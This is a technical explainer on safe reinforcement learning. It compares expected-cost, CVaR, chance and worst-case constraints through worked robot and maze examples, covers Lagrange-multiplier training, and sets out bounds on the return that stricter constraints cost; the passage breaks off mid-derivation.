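# Return lost to risk aversion under CVaR, chance and worst-case constraints in reinforcement learning

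## What do expected-cost, CVaR, chance and worst-case constraints each require?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts events the designers want to limit, and sets a ceiling on how much cost the agent may accumulate. Researchers define this ceiling in several ways, which are all called safety but allow quite different behaviour.

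Suppose a delivery robot works on a university campus, and each shift is one episode. The robot's policy gives the probability of each action (drive on, slow down or wait at the kerb) in every situation. Each parcel earns one point of reward, and the return is the total for the shift. Foot traffic varies between shifts, so "return" on its own means the expected value, the average over many shifts. Every second within half a metre of a pedestrian adds one unit of cost. The operator sets a cost limit, d, of 25 units per shift.

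Researchers call this kind of task a constrained Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, a reward, and one or more costs with their limits. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for keeping cost separate from reward, which is that if a collision only subtracts 100 points, an agent may still choose to collide when it expects more reward elsewhere.

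### The four formulas

Write C for the total cost of one episode. C is random, because the surroundings are random and often the policy is too. (Many papers discount C, counting later costs for less. Here it is the plain total.)

The expected-cost constraint limits the average:

E[C] ≤ d

An expected-cost constraint limits average cost, so low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy can satisfy such a constraint with a violation in every episode, provided the violations are small enough. That is acceptable for some costs, and Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, give battery use and wear as examples. They contrast these with a robot working near people, where any collision counts as failure.

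The chance constraint limits how often an episode goes over:

P(C > d) ≤ ε

With ε = 0.05, one shift in twenty may exceed the limit, by any amount. People in finance call this a value-at-risk (VaR) constraint. VaR is the cost level that at most a fraction ε of episodes exceed. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, note that the largest loss can grow greatly without changing VaR. They consider this a weakness when rare losses are huge and a strength when those losses are hard to estimate well.

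CVaR, short for conditional value-at-risk, takes the size of the bad outcomes into account. Sort the episodes by cost, keep the worst fraction α, and average those. The constraint is that this average must not exceed d:

CVaR_α(C) = min over η of { η + E[max(0, C − η)] / α } ≤ d

In the formula, η is a trial cut-off. The second term divides the average excess of cost over η by α, which turns it into an average over the worst episodes only. The expression is smallest when η equals the VaR, and its value there is the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) derived the formula for investment portfolios in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*. With it, one can compute CVaR without first finding the VaR.

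The formula also works when the chosen fraction includes only part of an outcome's probability. Sarykalin and colleagues give an example with six equally likely losses. The worst 5/12 of the probability consists of the two largest losses and half of the third largest, so CVaR weights them 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. Averaging all the losses above the VaR would give a different number.

The worst-case constraint leaves no room for exceptions:

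P(C ≤ d) = 1

A worst-case constraint requires every episode that has any probability of occurring to keep its total cost at or below d, which is why much of the literature calls the constraint "almost sure". Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) show in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this is equivalent to requiring the agent, at each step, to take on no more cost than remains in its budget. The delivery robot with two units left may spend at most two more seconds close to pedestrians before the shift ends.

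Here α is the fraction of worst episodes that CVaR averages over, so α = 0.05 means the worst 5%, α = 1 gives the ordinary average, and a smaller α is stricter. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) use the same convention in *WCSAC*. Rockafellar and Uryasev instead use a confidence level, typically 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, where 0.95 refers to the worst 5%. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) likewise averages over the worst 1 − α. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use α for the confidence level in their CVaR problem and for the cost limit in their chance-constrained one. "CVaR at 0.9" can therefore mean the average over the worst 10% of episodes or the worst 90%, and the formula is the only reliable way to tell which.

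### One robot, four verdicts

Suppose the robot's cost is 10 in 90% of shifts and 100 in the other 10%, perhaps when lectures end just as it sets out. The cost limit is 25.

| Constraint | Quantity to compare | Value | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | average over all shifts | 19 | yes |
| Chance, ε = 0.1 | share of shifts above 25 | 10% | yes, exactly |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | average over the worst tenth | 100 | no |
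| Worst case | most expensive shift | 100 | no |

The robot's average cost is well below the limit, but its bad shifts reach four times the limit. The choice of α matters as much as the choice of CVaR. This robot would pass a CVaR constraint at α = 0.6, where the average over the worst 60% of shifts is exactly the limit of 25, and fail at any smaller α.

A policy can satisfy an expected-cost constraint and still exceed the limit in far more than a tenth of episodes. Yang and colleagues describe a two-step task in which each move brings one unit of reward and one of cost, with a cost limit of 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an average cost of 1.8, but it moves twice, and so exceeds the limit, in 81% of episodes. The task is a toy example designed to show this problem, but *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) reports something similar in trained agents. On simulated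 navigation tasks, two standard methods met their expected-cost constraint, but about half of the test episodes were still dangerous.

### How the constraints relate

For the same limit d, the worst-case constraint implies the other three. If no episode's cost can exceed d, then neither the average cost nor the average over the worst fraction of episodes can exceed d, and the probability of exceeding it is zero.

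A CVaR constraint at level α implies the expected-cost constraint, because the average cost of the worst episodes is at least the average over all episodes. It also implies the chance constraint with ε = α. If more than a fraction α of episodes exceeded d, the worst fraction α would all exceed d, and so would their average. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) likewise describes the policies that satisfy the CVaR constraint as a subset of those that satisfy the chance constraint.

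Satisfying either the chance constraint or the expected-cost constraint does not guarantee satisfying the other. In the two-step task, the average cost is within the limit, but the probability of exceeding the limit is too high. The reverse happens if the delivery robot's bad shifts have a cost of 1,000 instead of 100. Still only 10% of shifts exceed the limit, so the chance constraint at ε = 0.1 holds, but the average cost rises to 109, which violates the expected-cost constraint.

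The expected-cost, CVaR and worst-case constraints form a scale from loose to strict as α falls from 1 towards 0. The chance constraint is on this scale only at ε = 0, where it becomes the worst-case constraint. *SB-TRPO*, by Wagner and colleagues, uses the special case of a cost limit of zero. Because cost is never negative, an average of zero means no episode can have a cost above zero, so the expected-cost, CVaR and worst-case constraints coincide.

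"Worst case" has more than one meaning. The constraint above concerns the worst random outcome in one environment whose probabilities are fixed, even if the agent has to learn them. Robust reinforcement learning concerns the worst environment among several that might be the true one. For example, a robot that always satisfies the first kind of constraint in simulation can still violate it on real pavement that is icier than the simulator assumed. Kushwaha and colleagues treat the two as different problems that share some techniques. Tangri and Calliess consider a related variant, a bound that holds for every cost distribution with a given mean and variance. The "WC" in WCSAC also stands for "worst-case", although the method constrains CVaR. From here on, "worst case" without qualification means the worst random outcome in one fixed environment.

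### How a Lagrange multiplier trains a constrained agent

Most of the agents in later comparisons learn with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ that puts cost and reward on one scale. The agent maximises

J(π) − λ (E[C] − d)

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π. For a fixed λ this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. The difficulty lies in finding the right λ, and the method finds it during training. After each batch of episodes the algorithm compares the average cost with the limit and adjusts the weight, here in the standard form that *SafeDiSTL* (2026) gives:

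λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (average cost − d))

If the robot's average cost is 40 against a limit of 25, λ rises and the penalty for close passes grows. If the average is 15, λ falls and the robot has more freedom to hurry. Once λ settles, it roughly equals the extra return the robot could gain if the limit were raised by one unit. For a CVaR constraint, Chow and colleagues replace E[C] with the CVaR expression and learn the cut-off η along with the policy.

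Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that the multiplier λ tends to oscillate and overshoot, which makes agents break the limit during training. This happens because λ accumulates past violations and keeps rising until the average cost is back under d, by which time it may be too high. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used set of simulated tasks, a high starting value of λ makes exploration safer but can make the task harder to complete.

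### The price of a constraint and the measured loss

A stricter constraint can reduce return even if training works perfectly. The return lost is the best return any policy can achieve under the expected-cost constraint minus the best return under the stricter one, with the same limit d. This loss depends on the task, the limit and the constraint, but not on the learning algorithm.

Every policy that satisfies the CVaR or worst-case constraint also satisfies the expected-cost constraint, so the return lost to risk aversion cannot be negative under either. The loss can be negative under the chance constraint, which allows some policies with rare but enormous costs that the expected-cost constraint rules out. This happens when one of those policies has a higher return than every policy that satisfies the expected-cost constraint.

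Working out the price requires the best policy under each constraint, which is realistic for small, fully known problems and seldom for a simulated robot. Experimenters usually report what may be called the measured loss, the difference in return between two trained agents. The two quantities are connected by simple arithmetic:

measured loss = price + shortfall of the strict agent − shortfall of the expected-cost agent

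A shortfall is the gap between the best possible return under a constraint and the return the trained agent got. The measured loss overstates the return lost to risk aversion if the CVaR agent trained badly, and understates it, or even turns negative, if the expected-cost agent did. An agent that breaks its own limit can also distort the measured loss, because it may earn more than any permitted policy could.

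### Same limit or same safety?

There are two fair ways to compare agents, and they can give opposite answers.

One way to compare the two agents is to give both the same nominal limit and measure the return each achieves. This is the common practice. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark, gives the win to the algorithm with the highest reward among those whose cost stays below 25. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) similarly calls a policy safe if its average cost is within the limit. Its own method trains on safety information about individual states, but the score doesn't measure any protection this gives beyond a lower average cost.

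The nominal limit can also be a poor guide to how safely an agent behaves. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) trained a Lagrangian agent on a hard simulated driving task with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. The return was about 63.8 at all three limits, and the actual cost was between 40.7 and 46.5, above the limit every time. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact figures should be given little weight.

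The alternative is to match agents on realised safety by adjusting each one until, say, 5% of its episodes exceed 25 units, and then compare their returns. Another option is to plot return against violations for all the agents, as *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) does for industrial planning problems. In those problems, the ranking of algorithms changes with the weight a user puts on safety.

Chen and colleagues prove that whether a chance constraint or an expected-cost constraint allows more return depends on how tightly the expected-cost limit is set. The chance constraint caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state at δ, while the expected-cost constraint caps the expected share of time spent in unsafe states. If both limits are δ, the expected-cost constraint is looser, so its best return is at least as high, but it doesn't guarantee that a fraction 1 − δ of episodes are entirely safe. If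 its limit is tightened enough to guarantee this, the chance constraint allows at least as much return, because the tightened limit also rules out some policies that satisfy the chance constraint.

By definition, no policy that exceeds the cost limit in at most 5% of episodes can earn a higher return than the best policy under that chance constraint. The same holds for CVaR when the agents being compared have the same CVaR. In practice, a badly trained chance-constrained agent can still earn less than a well-trained expected-cost agent with a lower limit.

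## Why does a stricter constraint lower return, and when does it cost nothing?

An expected-cost constraint lets an agent exceed the limit in some episodes if it makes up for them in others. A stricter constraint reduces or removes this freedom, which lowers the best possible return if the agent was using it to earn more. The two tasks below are small enough to work out by hand. In both, the agent may choose actions at random, with any probabilities, and remember everything that has happened in the episode, so no policy that meets the stricter constraint could avoid the losses.

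### Two steps and a limit of 1.95

In Yang and colleagues' two-step task, each move adds one unit to both reward and cost, so one move stays within the cost limit of 1.95 and two moves exceed it.

Let p be the probability that the agent moves twice. In all other episodes it should move once, which earns the most possible without exceeding the limit. Its return is then 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, and its average cost is also 1 + p. Each constraint sets a different maximum for p.

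The expected-cost constraint allows 1 + p to rise to 1.95, so p = 0.95 and the best return is 1.95. The agent always makes one move and adds the other with probability 0.95, so it exceeds the limit in 95% of episodes. No other policy with this return exceeds the limit less often, because an agent that sometimes makes no move has to make both moves more often to keep its average at 1.95.

Yang and colleagues describe a policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step. Because it is only approximately optimal, it exceeds the limit less often than an optimal policy would, in 81% of episodes. Its average cost is 1.8, which is 0.15 below the limit. Yang and colleagues instead compare the limit with the expected cost after the agent has chosen to make the first move. That cost is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, which makes the policy look closer to the limit than it is on average.

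The chance constraint says directly that p may be at most ε, so the best return is 1 + ε.

CVaR takes one more step. If p were α or more, the worst fraction α of episodes would all have two moves, and their average cost would be 2. So p must be smaller than α, and the worst fraction then consists of a share p with cost 2 and a share α − p with cost 1. The average is

(2p + (α − p)) / α = 1 + p/α ≤ 1.95

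which gives p ≤ 0.95α and a best return of 1 + 0.95α. Counting every one-move episode, a mistake that Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, warn against, would give a CVaR of 1.0475 instead of 1.95 for the best policy at α = 0.05.

Under the worst-case constraint p must be zero, and the best return is 1.

| Constraint | Best return | At α = ε = 0.05 | Episodes over the limit | Price |
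|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1.95 | 1.95 | 95% | none, by definition |
| Chance | 1 + ε | 1.05 | 5% | 0.90 |
| CVaR | 1 + 0.95α | 1.0475 | 4.75% | 0.9025 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0.95 |

The three stricter constraints each reduce return by nearly half. The chance constraint would increase return for any ε above 0.95, but a constraint that loose would not guarantee safety.

The loss is this large because moves are indivisible. An agent that must keep its total cost within 1.95 in every episode can make only one move, and it can't use the remaining 0.95. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that worst-case problems include the knapsack problem as a special case. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of whole items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. Their "anytime" constraint limits the running total at every step,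 which is equivalent to the worst-case constraint when costs are never negative. The two-step task corresponds to a bag of capacity 1.95 and two items of weight 1. An expected-cost constraint in effect lets the agent pack 95% of the second item, by packing it in 95% of episodes.

Small changes to the limit can therefore have a large effect on return. If d rises from 1.95 to 2, the agent can move twice every time under all four constraints, so the stricter constraints no longer lower return. The increase of 0.05 raises return by 0.05 under the expected-cost constraint and by 1 under the worst-case constraint. McMahan and Zhu prove that such jumps are possible in general, because the best return under a worst-case limit is a discontinuous function of the limit and of the costs.

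In this task, the expected-cost agent's whole advantage in return over the others comes from randomizing. A deterministic agent makes zero, one or two moves in every episode, and only zero and one satisfy any of the constraints (leaving aside α = 1 and ε = 1). Its best return is therefore 1 under every constraint, so the stricter ones would not lower it.

### A maze with a guard

In the two-step task, risk comes only from the agent's own coin flip, but in most real tasks it comes from the environment. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) introduced a small grid maze with two paths to a target. The short path crosses a zone where a guard sometimes demands payment, and the long path avoids the zone. In the paper's version, the guard is present in 20% of episodes, and the payment, which averages 32 points, is subtracted from the reward. The short path has the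 higher average return, and the long path has the better CVaR.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) turns the maze into a constrained task by making the payment a separate cost. The agent earns 16 points at the target and loses one point for each of its first 32 steps, so the long path earns less. The short path costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one, while the long path always costs 4. The cost limit is 5, and the agent can't see in advance whether the guard is there. The paper uses guard probabilities of 0.15 and 0.1, and the calculations here use 0.1.

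The short path has an expected cost of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8. This is below the limit and slightly below the cost of the long path, so the best policy under the expected-cost constraint always takes the short path.

For the other constraints, let q be the share of episodes in which the agent takes the short path. The agent meets the guard in 0.1q of all episodes. With ε = 0.05, the chance constraint requires 0.1q ≤ 0.05, so the agent may take the short path in at most half of episodes.

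With α = 0.05, CVaR looks at the worst 5% of episodes. These include all the meetings with the guard, at a cost of 20, and the rest come from the long path, at a cost of 4:

(20 × 0.1q + 4 × (0.05 − 0.1q)) / 0.05 = 4 + 32q ≤ 5

This gives q ≤ 1/32, or about 3%. The long path alone uses four of the five permitted units, which leaves only one for worse outcomes. Under the worst-case constraint, q is zero because any chance of meeting the guard breaks the limit.

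If the long path takes ten more steps and so earns ten fewer points, average return falls by 5 points under the chance constraint, about 9.7 under CVaR and 10 under the worst-case constraint. McCarthy and colleagues call the long path the risk-optimal one. This is nearly exact under CVaR, where the optimal policy takes it in about 97% of episodes, although the agents they trained did not always learn to take it. They also describe α = 0.05 as keeping cost within the limit in 95% of episodes. Taken literally, that is the chance constraint, which an agent could satisfy while taking the short path half the time.

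### A guard who charges 200

Now raise the guard's charge from 20 to 200 and leave everything else alone. The short path costs 21.8 on average, so the expected-cost constraint becomes

21.8q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 17.8q ≤ 5

and the agent may take the short path in only about 5.6% of episodes. The CVaR calculation, with 200 in place of 20, gives 4 + 392q ≤ 5, or about 0.26%. The chance constraint still permits 50%.

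| Constraint | Short path, guard charges 20 | Short path, guard charges 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 100% | 5.6% |
| Chance, ε = 0.05 | 50% | 50% |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 3.1% | 0.26% |
| Worst case | 0% | 0% |

The higher charge doesn't affect the chance constraint, because the constraint doesn't depend on how far the cost exceeds the limit. With the guard's higher charge, the best policy that satisfies the constraint has an average cost of 12.9, more than twice the limit.

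The worst-case constraint also doesn't depend on how far the limit is exceeded, since 20 and 200 are both over it, or on how likely that is. The short path would remain off limits even if the guard appeared once in a million episodes. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) use this to practical advantage in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*. To work out which actions are safe, a learner needs to know only which outcomes are possible, not how likely each one is, which is harder to estimate. It does have to see each possible outcome at least once, so very rare dangers take many samples to discover.

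Expected cost and CVaR depend on both probability and severity. As the guard's charge grows, the share of episodes that the CVaR constraint allows on the short path shrinks roughly in inverse proportion. Under the expected-cost constraint, the allowed share stays the same until the charge passes 32, where the short path's average cost reaches 5, and then falls quickly.

If the long path earns ten points less, the return lost by using CVaR instead of the expected-cost constraint drops from about 9.7 points to about 0.5. CVaR has become stricter, but the expected-cost constraint has tightened even more, so the difference in return between them has shrunk. The loss for the chance constraint, measured the same way, is now negative, about −4.4 points, because it permits far more use of the short path than the expected-cost constraint does. A small loss therefore doesn't show that a constraint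 is lenient, and a negative one can mean that the supposedly stricter constraint has stopped protecting against the worst danger in the task.

### What the coin does

In the maze, an agent that must choose a single path takes the long one under every constraint except expected cost with the lower-cost guard. Randomising between paths lets the agent use the risk that the constraint still allows. Under the chance constraint, this recovers half of the return lost by taking the long path.

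A reasonable objection is that the 5% risk is an average over episodes and over the coin. Once the coin has picked the short path, the chance of meeting the guard is 10%, and whoever bears the loss in that episode gets no benefit from the episodes in which the agent was careful. An operator who wants at most a 5% risk on every run needs a stricter rule than the chance constraint, and would give up more return to get it.

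Randomising between policies is more troublesome under CVaR, because mixing two permitted policies can produce a forbidden one. Suppose the guard charges 20 and appears in only 0.8% of episodes. An agent that always takes the short path has a CVaR of 4.88 at α = 0.05, and one that always takes the long path has a CVaR of 4. Both satisfy the limit of 5. An agent that tosses a fair coin between them has a CVaR of 5.28, which exceeds the limit. It meets the guard half as often as the short-path agent, but the rest of its worst 5% consists of long-path episodes costing 4 instead of short-path episodes costing 2. Křetínský and Meggendorfer identify this non-linearity as a basic difference between CVaR and both expected cost and VaR. They show that several CVaR constraints together can force an agent to act without randomising, which makes the problem computationally hard.

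Randomising between actions does not raise the achievable return under a worst-case constraint. McMahan and Zhu prove that for any randomised policy there is a deterministic one that earns at least as much and never accumulates more cost. Wherever the randomised policy would choose among several actions at random, the deterministic one takes the action with the highest expected return. This is safe because every action the randomised policy might have picked already had to satisfy the constraint.

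### When the price is zero

Replacing an expected-cost constraint with a CVaR or worst-case constraint loses no return exactly when at least one of the best policies under the expected-cost constraint also satisfies the stricter one.

In the simplest case, a constraint doesn't reduce return because its limit doesn't bind. If the maze had a limit of 20, the agent could take the short path every time under all four constraints. A limit can also bind under one constraint and not another. If the guard charges 20 and appears in 4% of episodes, the short path satisfies the chance constraint at ε = 0.05, so that constraint doesn't reduce return. But the short path's CVaR is 16.4, far above the limit of 5.

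A stricter constraint also doesn't reduce return if the policy with the lowest expected cost has the same cost in every episode, because its average and worst costs are then equal. A short path that always cost 3.8 would be acceptable under every constraint. A predictable environment isn't enough, though. In the two-step task, only the agent's own coin is random, and the worst-case constraint still reduces return by 0.95.

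Castellano and colleagues give an example in which costs vary under a typical expected-cost policy, but the stricter constraint still does not lower return. The agent can go left or right. Going left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and returns the agent to where it was. Going right ends the episode. The limit is 5 units of damage.

The best policy under the worst-case constraint goes left five times and then right, for a return of 5. Under the expected-cost constraint, Castellano and colleagues give a policy that goes left with probability 5/6 every time, which averages 5 units of damage and a return of 5. No policy can do better, because reward and damage are equal. So the worst-case guarantee does not lower the return, and the two policies differ only in how the damage is spread across episodes. The randomized policy exceeds 5 units of damage in about a third of episodes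 and 10 units in about 13%, and in one episode out of six it leaves immediately with no reward.

This works because five units of damage fit exactly into a limit of 5. With a limit of 5.5, the expected-cost agent could earn 5.5, but the worst-case agent could still earn only 5, for the same reason that 0.95 goes unused in the two-step task.

The worst-case constraint doesn't necessarily lower average return when damage is random. In a second version, Castellano and colleagues let each step left do damage with probability 0.6. The worst-case agent keeps going left until it has taken five units of damage, then leaves. That takes 5/0.6 ≈ 8.3 steps on average, which is also the best average return under the expected-cost constraint. The worst-case agent's return now varies but never drops below 5, while the expected-cost policy that goes left with a fixed probability earns nothing in about 11%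 of episodes.

### Why memory matters

All of this depends on the agent counting its damage. In Castellano and colleagues' task the agent is always in the same place, so an agent without memory has to use the same probabilities at every step. If it goes left with any probability above zero, it could go left six times, which the worst-case constraint forbids. It therefore has to go right immediately, for a return of zero, whereas an agent that counts meets the same constraint without losing any return.

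McMahan and Zhu show the same thing with a single random event. At the first step, the agent incurs a cost of either B or 0 with equal probability, whatever it does. At the second step, it can take a reward x at a cost of B, or decline. Its total cost must never exceed B. An agent that remembers the first cost takes the reward only when that cost was 0, and earns x/2 on average. An agent without memory must always decline, because the first cost might have been B, so it earns nothing. If the limit applies only to expected cost, the best return is still x/2, and an agent can get it without memory by taking the reward at random half the time. Its total cost then reaches 2B in a quarter of episodes.

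Under the expected-cost constraint, the agent doesn't need to remember how much cost it has incurred, because one more unit raises the average by the same amount whether the total so far is zero or fifty. Under the worst-case constraint, that unit is allowed only if the total stays within the limit. Under CVaR, it counts only if the episode's total passes the cut-off η, and whether it does depends on the total so far.

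The agent doesn't need to remember the whole episode. Castellano and colleagues prove that under a worst-case constraint, it is enough to add a counter of the remaining budget to the state. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, use a similar counter for chance constraints. They round the starting budget down and each charge up, so that the counter never overstates the remaining budget.

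A counter helps only if the cost arrives in pieces small enough for the agent to react. In the maze, the guard takes 20 units at once, so the limit is already broken when the agent finds out. This is why, although both agents have perfect memory, the worst-case constraint can be met without lowering return in Castellano and colleagues' task but removes the short path's entire advantage in the maze.

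Under a chance constraint, memory can also make an agent less careful. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) study systems that must stay inside a safe region for a whole run with at least a given probability. They prove that an optimal policy needs only one extra bit of memory, which records whether the run has already left the safe region, and a random choice at the start between two deterministic policies. A run that has left the safe region can't fail again, so from then on the agent can ignore safety and pursue its other goals. A delivery robot with a cost of 26 against a limit of 25 would have no reason to keep its distance from pedestrians for the rest of the shift. Schmid and colleagues warn that such policies can be "controversial", and that when every safe action has a high cost, the optimal policy may choose one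 that will probably violate safety.

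## How much return can a stricter constraint take away in theory?

Calculating the losses in the two-step task and the maze required solving each task completely, which is rarely possible for a real robot. Researchers have also proved general bounds on the loss that require only a few facts about a task, such as how much return a very safe policy earns. The simplest bounds concern the return an agent can get from its cost budget.

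### What is one more unit of budget worth?

Let V(d) be the best return under the expected-cost constraint with limit d. Raising the limit never lowers V(d), since any policy that meets the lower limit also meets the higher one. V(d) is also concave in d, so each unit increase in d adds no more return than the one before it.

This follows because the agent can mix policies. Suppose it tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between the best policy for a limit of 10 and the best policy for a limit of 30. Its average cost is then at most 20, and its average return is halfway between V(10) and V(30). The best policy for a limit of 20 must earn at least as much. The same argument works for any two limits and any bias of the coin.

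Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove concavity for discounted tasks without randomly choosing between policies at the start. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends taking each action in each situation. Return and average cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any blend of two policies' shares, a single policy can produce the same blend by randomising its action at each step.

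The maze with the guard who charges 200 gives an example of such a curve. The long path costs 4 and the short path 21.8 on average. Between budgets of 4 and 21.8, each extra unit lets the agent take the short path in another 5.6% of episodes. If the short path earns ten points more, each of those units raises the average return by 0.56 points, and budget beyond 21.8 adds no return.

The optimal Lagrange multiplier λ measures this value. For the right λ, no policy's return, after the penalty for cost, can exceed the best return under the constraint:

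J(π) − λ(E[C] − d) ≤ V(d) for every policy π

Paternain and colleagues prove that such a λ exists if rewards are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below the limit. Now change the limit to d′. Any policy that meets the new limit has an average cost of at most d′, so its return is at most V(d) + λ(d′ − d). This gives

V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ(d′ − d)

*Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) derives the same inequality for several constraints at once. One more unit of budget adds at most λ to the best return, and one unit less removes at least λ. Where the curve is smooth, λ is its slope. At a corner, a range of multipliers is optimal. In the two-step task with a limit of 2, for example, extra budget adds no return but each unit taken away lowers the return by one unit, so any λ between 0 and 1 is optimal.

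Mixing also explains why the best permitted policy has an average cost of exactly d when the constraint matters. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers tasks in which every policy with the highest possible return breaks the limit. If the best permitted policy had an average cost below d, the agent could mix in a little of a policy with the highest possible return, which would raise its return while keeping the average cost within d. The original policy would then not be the best permitted one, so its average cost must equal d.

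By the inequality above, an expected-cost agent that leaves s units of its budget unspent earns at least λs less than the best policy. In the two-step task, the policy that moves with probability 0.9 leaves 0.15 units unspent at λ = 1, and its return of 1.8 is exactly 0.15 below the best. It is harder to say whether a small change to a trained policy would recover the loss. Fan and colleagues show that spending some of the leftover budget raises return if, near the current policy, the changes that increase cost also increase reward. They warn that the amount of unspent budget does not by itself measure how much reward an agent could gain this way.

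None of this holds under the stricter constraints. In the two-step task, the best policy under the worst-case constraint leaves budget unused until the limit reaches 2, when its return jumps. Under CVaR with α = 0.05, the best return rises from 1 to almost 1.05 as the limit rises from 1 towards 2, and then also jumps to 2. A single penalty per unit of budget is of little use when the return changes this unevenly with the limit.

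### Tightening the limit

How much return can an operator lose by lowering the expected-cost limit from d to d − Δ, perhaps to leave a safety margin?

Take the best policy for the old limit and a cautious policy whose average cost is φ below the old limit, where φ is at least Δ. If the agent uses the cautious policy in a share Δ/φ of episodes, its average cost falls to d − Δ or less. It gives up return only in those episodes, so

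V(d) − V(d − Δ) ≤ (Δ/φ) × (V(d) − return of the cautious policy)

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) proves a bound of this kind by the same mixing argument. The bound can be made independent of the two policies if the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. No return can then exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99, so the loss is at most Δ/((1 − γ)φ).

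Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, reach a similar bound through the multiplier. They use the margin ξ by which some policy beats the new, tighter limit. With the penalty included, that policy scores at least its own return plus λξ, and this can't be more than the best return under the constraint. Hence λ is at most 1/((1 − γ)ξ). Since moving back up to the old limit adds at most λΔ, the loss from tightening is at most

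Δ/((1 − γ)ξ)

Their bound is the weaker of the two, because ξ is smaller than φ, but it makes clear that the danger comes from a steep curve. It also gives some support to Chen and colleagues, who interpret the multiplier λ as a measure of how hard a constraint is to satisfy, because for a given range of returns, λ can be large only if every policy's margin is small.

The delivery robot shows why the margin matters. Suppose it can deliver 100 parcels in a shift at an average cost of 25, exactly the limit, or stay parked and deliver none. The operator then lowers the limit to 24. If a parked shift has no cost, the robot needs to park in one shift out of 25, which loses an average of 4 parcels per shift. If it parks on a busy corner, where passers-by raise the cost of a parked shift to 20, it has to park in one shift out of five and loses an average of 20 parcels. If a parked shift has a cost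 of 24, it has to park every time and loses all 100.

The mixing bound is exact in all three cases. The bound based on ξ goes to infinity as the cost of parking approaches 24. At a parking cost of 23.5, ξ is 0.5 and the bound is 200 parcels, twice what the robot could deliver, although the true loss is about 67. If parking cost more than 24, no policy could meet the new limit.

Tightening the constraint hurts in two ways, by raising Δ and by shrinking ξ. Zaccaria and colleagues face this problem with agents that see only part of their surroundings and remember only recent observations. The short memory makes cost estimates slightly wrong, so the researchers propose lowering the cost limit by the size of the possible error. This guarantees that the true cost stays within the original limit but weakens the guarantee on return.

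The multiplier also bounds the gap between Chen and colleagues' chance constraint, which caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state at δ, and an expected-cost limit tight enough to enforce it. In an episode of T + 1 steps, a single unsafe step takes up a share 1/(T + 1) of the time, so it is enough to limit the expected share of unsafe time to δ/(T + 1), though *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a condition is sufficient and not equivalent. Chen and colleagues prove that the best return under the chance constraint is at most the best return at this tight limit plus

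λδT/(T + 1)

where λ is the multiplier at the tight limit. The best return when the expected share of unsafe time may be as high as δ is also below this ceiling. So λδT/(T + 1) is also a bound on the return lost by replacing that looser constraint with the chance constraint.

The bound is useful if λ is known and small. If λ is unknown, one has to use the margin ξ instead, which can't exceed δ/(T + 1) because the share of unsafe time is never negative. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the bound then guarantees nothing, because it is at least 999 times the largest difference in return between any two policies.

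### Guarantees from mixing policies

Mixing a risky policy with a safe one across episodes gives more useful guarantees for CVaR and chance constraints.

For CVaR, assume that costs are never negative and that some policy has zero cost. Let V_E be the best return under the expected-cost constraint and V_0 the best return of any zero-cost policy. In each episode, with probability α the agent uses the policy that achieves V_E, and otherwise it uses the policy that achieves V_0. Its average cost is at most αd.

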